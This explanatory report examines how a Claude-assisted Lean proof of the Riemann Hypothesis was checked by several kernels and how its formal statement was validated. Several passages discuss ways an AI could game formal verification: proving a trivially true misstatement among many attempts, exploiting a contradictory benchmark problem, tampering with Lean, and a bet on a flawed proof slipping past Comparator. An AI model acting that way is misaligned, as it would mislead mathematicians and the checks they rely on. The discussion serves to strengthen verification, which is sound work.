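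The list of axioms mattered more than usual for this theorem. Large parts of number theory rest on results of the form "if the generalised Riemann Hypothesis holds, then ...", and a model trained on this literature could easily cite one of them as if somebody had proved the hypothesis. In Lean, such an assumption must be either an axiom, which appears in the list, or a condition of the final theorem, which the comparison of statements finds. The program that lists the axioms follows every reference back from the final theorem, so it finds any axiom the proof uses, even one in file 90,000.

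### Five checkers, perhaps three opinions

nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds to check the export, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. In the Lean Kernel Arena the two need almost the same processor time for Mathlib, so con-leche probably spread the work over many processor cores. lean4lean also accepted all 175,187 files. Five of them first hit its limit on computation steps and passed when Sutherland raised the limit. The joint statement adds con-ron and the official kernel to the list.

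*Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, an article in the Hindustan Times, argues that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another written in a different language. That is a reasonable assumption about accidental bugs, but it had failed as recently as August, when the official kernel and nanoda turned out to share a mistake about which types are propositions.

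It would also be more cautious to count the five programs as three independent checks, since lean4lean closely follows the official kernel and con-ron matches con-leche on every test in the Arena.

Con-leche's acceptance may be worth more than the other two. According to the joint statement, con-leche and con-ron have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. ENTER.CO reports such a proof for nanoda too, but the joint statement does not. If these proofs cover the programs that ran, con-leche's acceptance rules out the kind of flaw found over the summer. The joint statement also presents the proofs as an answer to worries about Lean's underlying logic, but Gödel's theorem means they can answer those worries only under a further assumption.

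Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all five checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. This holds for the proof's steps, but the formal theorem might not correctly state the Riemann Hypothesis, and none of the checkers would detect that.

### What "Riemann Hypothesis" means in Mathlib

Pollack's second question, "What theorem is it?", came down to a single definition. Mathlib already contained a proposition called `RiemannHypothesis`, and two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that. In words, Mathlib's definition is:

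For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, ..., and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The exclusion of 1 looks odd to a mathematician, because the zeta function has no value there. In Lean, every function has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib's ζ(1) is an arbitrary number. If that number had been 0 and the definition had not excluded 1, the formal statement would have been false. A reader has to look for details like this because no kernel can.

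A reader also has to be satisfied that Mathlib's ζ is the zeta function. Its definition is technical, but nobody has to take it on trust, because two properties are enough to identify the function:

- If the real part of s is greater than 1, then ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...
- ζ is differentiable, in the sense of complex analysis, at every s except 1.

By a standard theorem, only one function has both properties away from 1, and Mathlib contains proofs of both. The reader still has to trust that Mathlib's complex numbers, derivatives and infinite sums are the usual ones. Thousands of other theorems use them, and a serious mistake in any of these definitions would have made familiar results fail.

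Sutherland tried another approach too. He examined whether Alpöge's theorem could be used to prove other statements that are known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A result of Jeffrey Lagarias from 2002 shows why such statements are useful to a sceptical reader. Write σ(n) for the sum of the divisors of n, and H(n) for 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. The Riemann Hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n ≥ 1,

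σ(n) ≤ H(n) + e^H(n) · ln H(n).

For n = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. The inequality involves no complex numbers and no zeta function, so someone who doubts Mathlib's complex analysis could read it instead of Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. They would still need a formal proof that connects the two statements.

### Why it helps that the definition came first

The definition came from Mathlib, not from Alpöge. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how the zeta function, the related Dirichlet L-functions and a formal statement of the hypothesis were added to Mathlib. The paper appeared in a journal in July 2025, more than a year before Alpöge began working on the problem in earnest on 6 October 2026.

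This matters even if a proof's author is honest. Suppose that each attempt to write a conjecture in Lean has a 2 percent chance of producing a version that is trivially true by mistake. A model that writes 50 versions and tries to prove all of them has a 64 percent chance of including at least one trivial version, and that is the version it will prove. With a definition that other people fixed in advance, the model has only one statement to try to prove.

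Age alone is not enough reason to trust a formal statement. The CombiBench problem about periodic words also existed before a model exploited the contradiction in it, but probably nobody had tried to build on that statement. Loeffler and Stoll's project used its L-functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which says that a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... contains infinitely many primes as long as the first term and the step have no common factor. If the functions had been badly wrong, that proof would probably have failed. The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis had not been tested this way, since nobody could prove it, but it is one line long and many people had read it.

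In May 2025, on the Lean community's forum, González (2025) announced in *MENTA v6* a full formalization of a statement equivalent to the hypothesis and said that it contained no `sorry`. Five minutes later Michael Rothgang replied with lines from the files, one of which had a comment calling it a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function. Unless the definition of the function is fixed beforehand, a stub can make the hypothesis trivially true. If the stub returned 1 for every s, for example, the function would have no zeros.

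Alpöge's five theorems include the classical hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, for all moduli and characters, but not to the wider families of L-functions that number theorists study. Sutherland's comparison covers all five theorems. The joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis, so anyone who wants to rely on the other theorems should first read how they are stated.

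### Certified, but not yet accepted

On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as "Unsolved". Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller* explains that the institute considers an award only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, survived at least two years of scrutiny and won general acceptance among mathematicians. Even if a journal had published the proof before the end of 2026, no award could come until late 2028. The prize goes to people, and the rules do not mention AI.

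Early in December, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the institute had not decided what to do and that the rules came from "a pre-AI era". International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that any award must wait until formal verification is complete. This seems inconsistent with a joint statement that had already certified the proof, unless Bridson meant the runs Sutherland had not finished.

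Mathematicians seem to believe the theorem but not to feel that they have a proof of it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and noted that no human understands it yet. James Maynard of Oxford was excited by the result but slightly unsatisfied that the proof came from AI. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft that explains the methods, and Alpöge intends to write the argument out properly.

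### Does volume hide flaws?

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), two of the three people who attacked formal verification in 1979, returned to the subject that November. *The Industrialization of Noise* criticizes the 722 AI-written manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, 162 of which came with Lean proofs. They do not mention Alpöge's proof, but it is a good test of their argument because nobody has asked Lean's users to accept a larger one.

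They make three main objections. The first is that a model may mistranslate a conjecture into Lean and then produce a flawless proof of something else, so mathematicians have to spend days on the definitions before they can consider the proof. The misstated problems in CombiBench and FormalMath support this. The objection applies fully to an obscure open problem whose only specification comes from the model that produced the claimed proof, but much less to the Riemann Hypothesis, whose specification was short, public and written by other people.

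Next, they argue that formal checking only moves trust around, because a reader of a Lean proof has to trust the model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. The model's reasoning does not belong on this list, since checkers would have given the same verdict on Alpöge's export if a random number generator had written it. The rest of the list is fair, but the checks in November spread that trust over several kernels, two compilers besides the one for C++, and dozens of machines.

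DeMillo and Lipton also cite the Collatz "disproof" and wrongly say that nanoda missed it because of blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel. The two programs had unrelated flaws, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the file. The mistake about propositions, which both programs shared, would have been a better example.

They claim that the sheer number of generated proofs "guarantees that most flaws will go undetected". A longer proof does have more chances to contain an accidental error that the kernel misses. Suppose that once in a billion lines, a model accidentally writes an invalid step that the kernel accepts because of a flaw. For a proof of 1,000 lines, the risk is one in a million. For Alpöge's 17 million lines, it is about 1.7 percent, which is too high for a famous theorem. A second checker that misses a tenth of these steps lowers the risk to 0.17 percent, and a third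 lowers it further. The rate is invented, but the calculation shows that volume is a reason to use more checkers, and that each one must check the entire proof.

Flaws in a long proof are much harder for people to find than for programs, because a kernel checks line 16,000,000 the same way it checks line 1. On the day of Alpöge's release, news also came of a rival draft by Alessandro Masullo, about 900 pages long and written without AI. He had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it. Masullo says the draft is far from ready, so the delay is not a criticism of anyone, but it suggests that careful reading could not have established whether a 17-million-line proof was correct.

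Their last objection is that an unreadable proof is useless even if it is correct, because a verdict gives one bit of information and teaches nobody anything. They are right that the main value of a proof usually lies in its ideas, and Litt and Maynard were missing those. But the verdict has some use, because a number theorist whose theorem begins "if the generalised Riemann Hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions" can now remove the condition without understanding Claude's argument. DeMillo and Lipton anticipated this reply, arguing that nobody systematically goes back to delete such conditions and that interesting work is valid with or without them. That may be true of the papers already in print, but the verdict still helps someone who needs the unconditional result for a new proof.

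The November record is not evidence against their point about attention. Dozens of people rebuilt this proof within a day because it was the Riemann Hypothesis. Nobody will do the same for each of 162 Lean proofs about lesser problems, let alone for the next few thousand. For those, a judge needs the comparison, the axiom list and the other checkers to run automatically, and somebody still has to read every new statement.

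### An open bet

In September, Max and Thomas bet on whether a flawed AI-generated proof could pass Comparator and survive 48 hours of expert attention. Alpöge's proof is the first serious candidate. Experts began studying it immediately, and the 48 hours had passed by 23 November. Max wins if the proof has passed Comparator and someone now finds a flaw in it.

No account up to early December reports such a flaw, and the bet has not been settled. Max's argument does not depend on this proof, because he expects laboratories to spend a lot of money on training on theorem proving. Thomas has two more reasons to think experts would notice a cheat. Code that interferes with Lean has to use a few distinctive functions, which a text search can find. Investigators can also automate the test that the faulty Collatz definition fails. A program can write every definition in an export back out as ordinary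 Lean source and report any that the elaborator rejects.

Such programs suit a proof of 17 million lines because they can check a file of any length. But they look for tampering with Lean, and Thomas admits that he has thought less about errors in the statements that judges supply. Max would also win with such an error, if it was subtle enough. One was unlikely in the Riemann Hypothesis, because its one-line definition had been public for more than a year.
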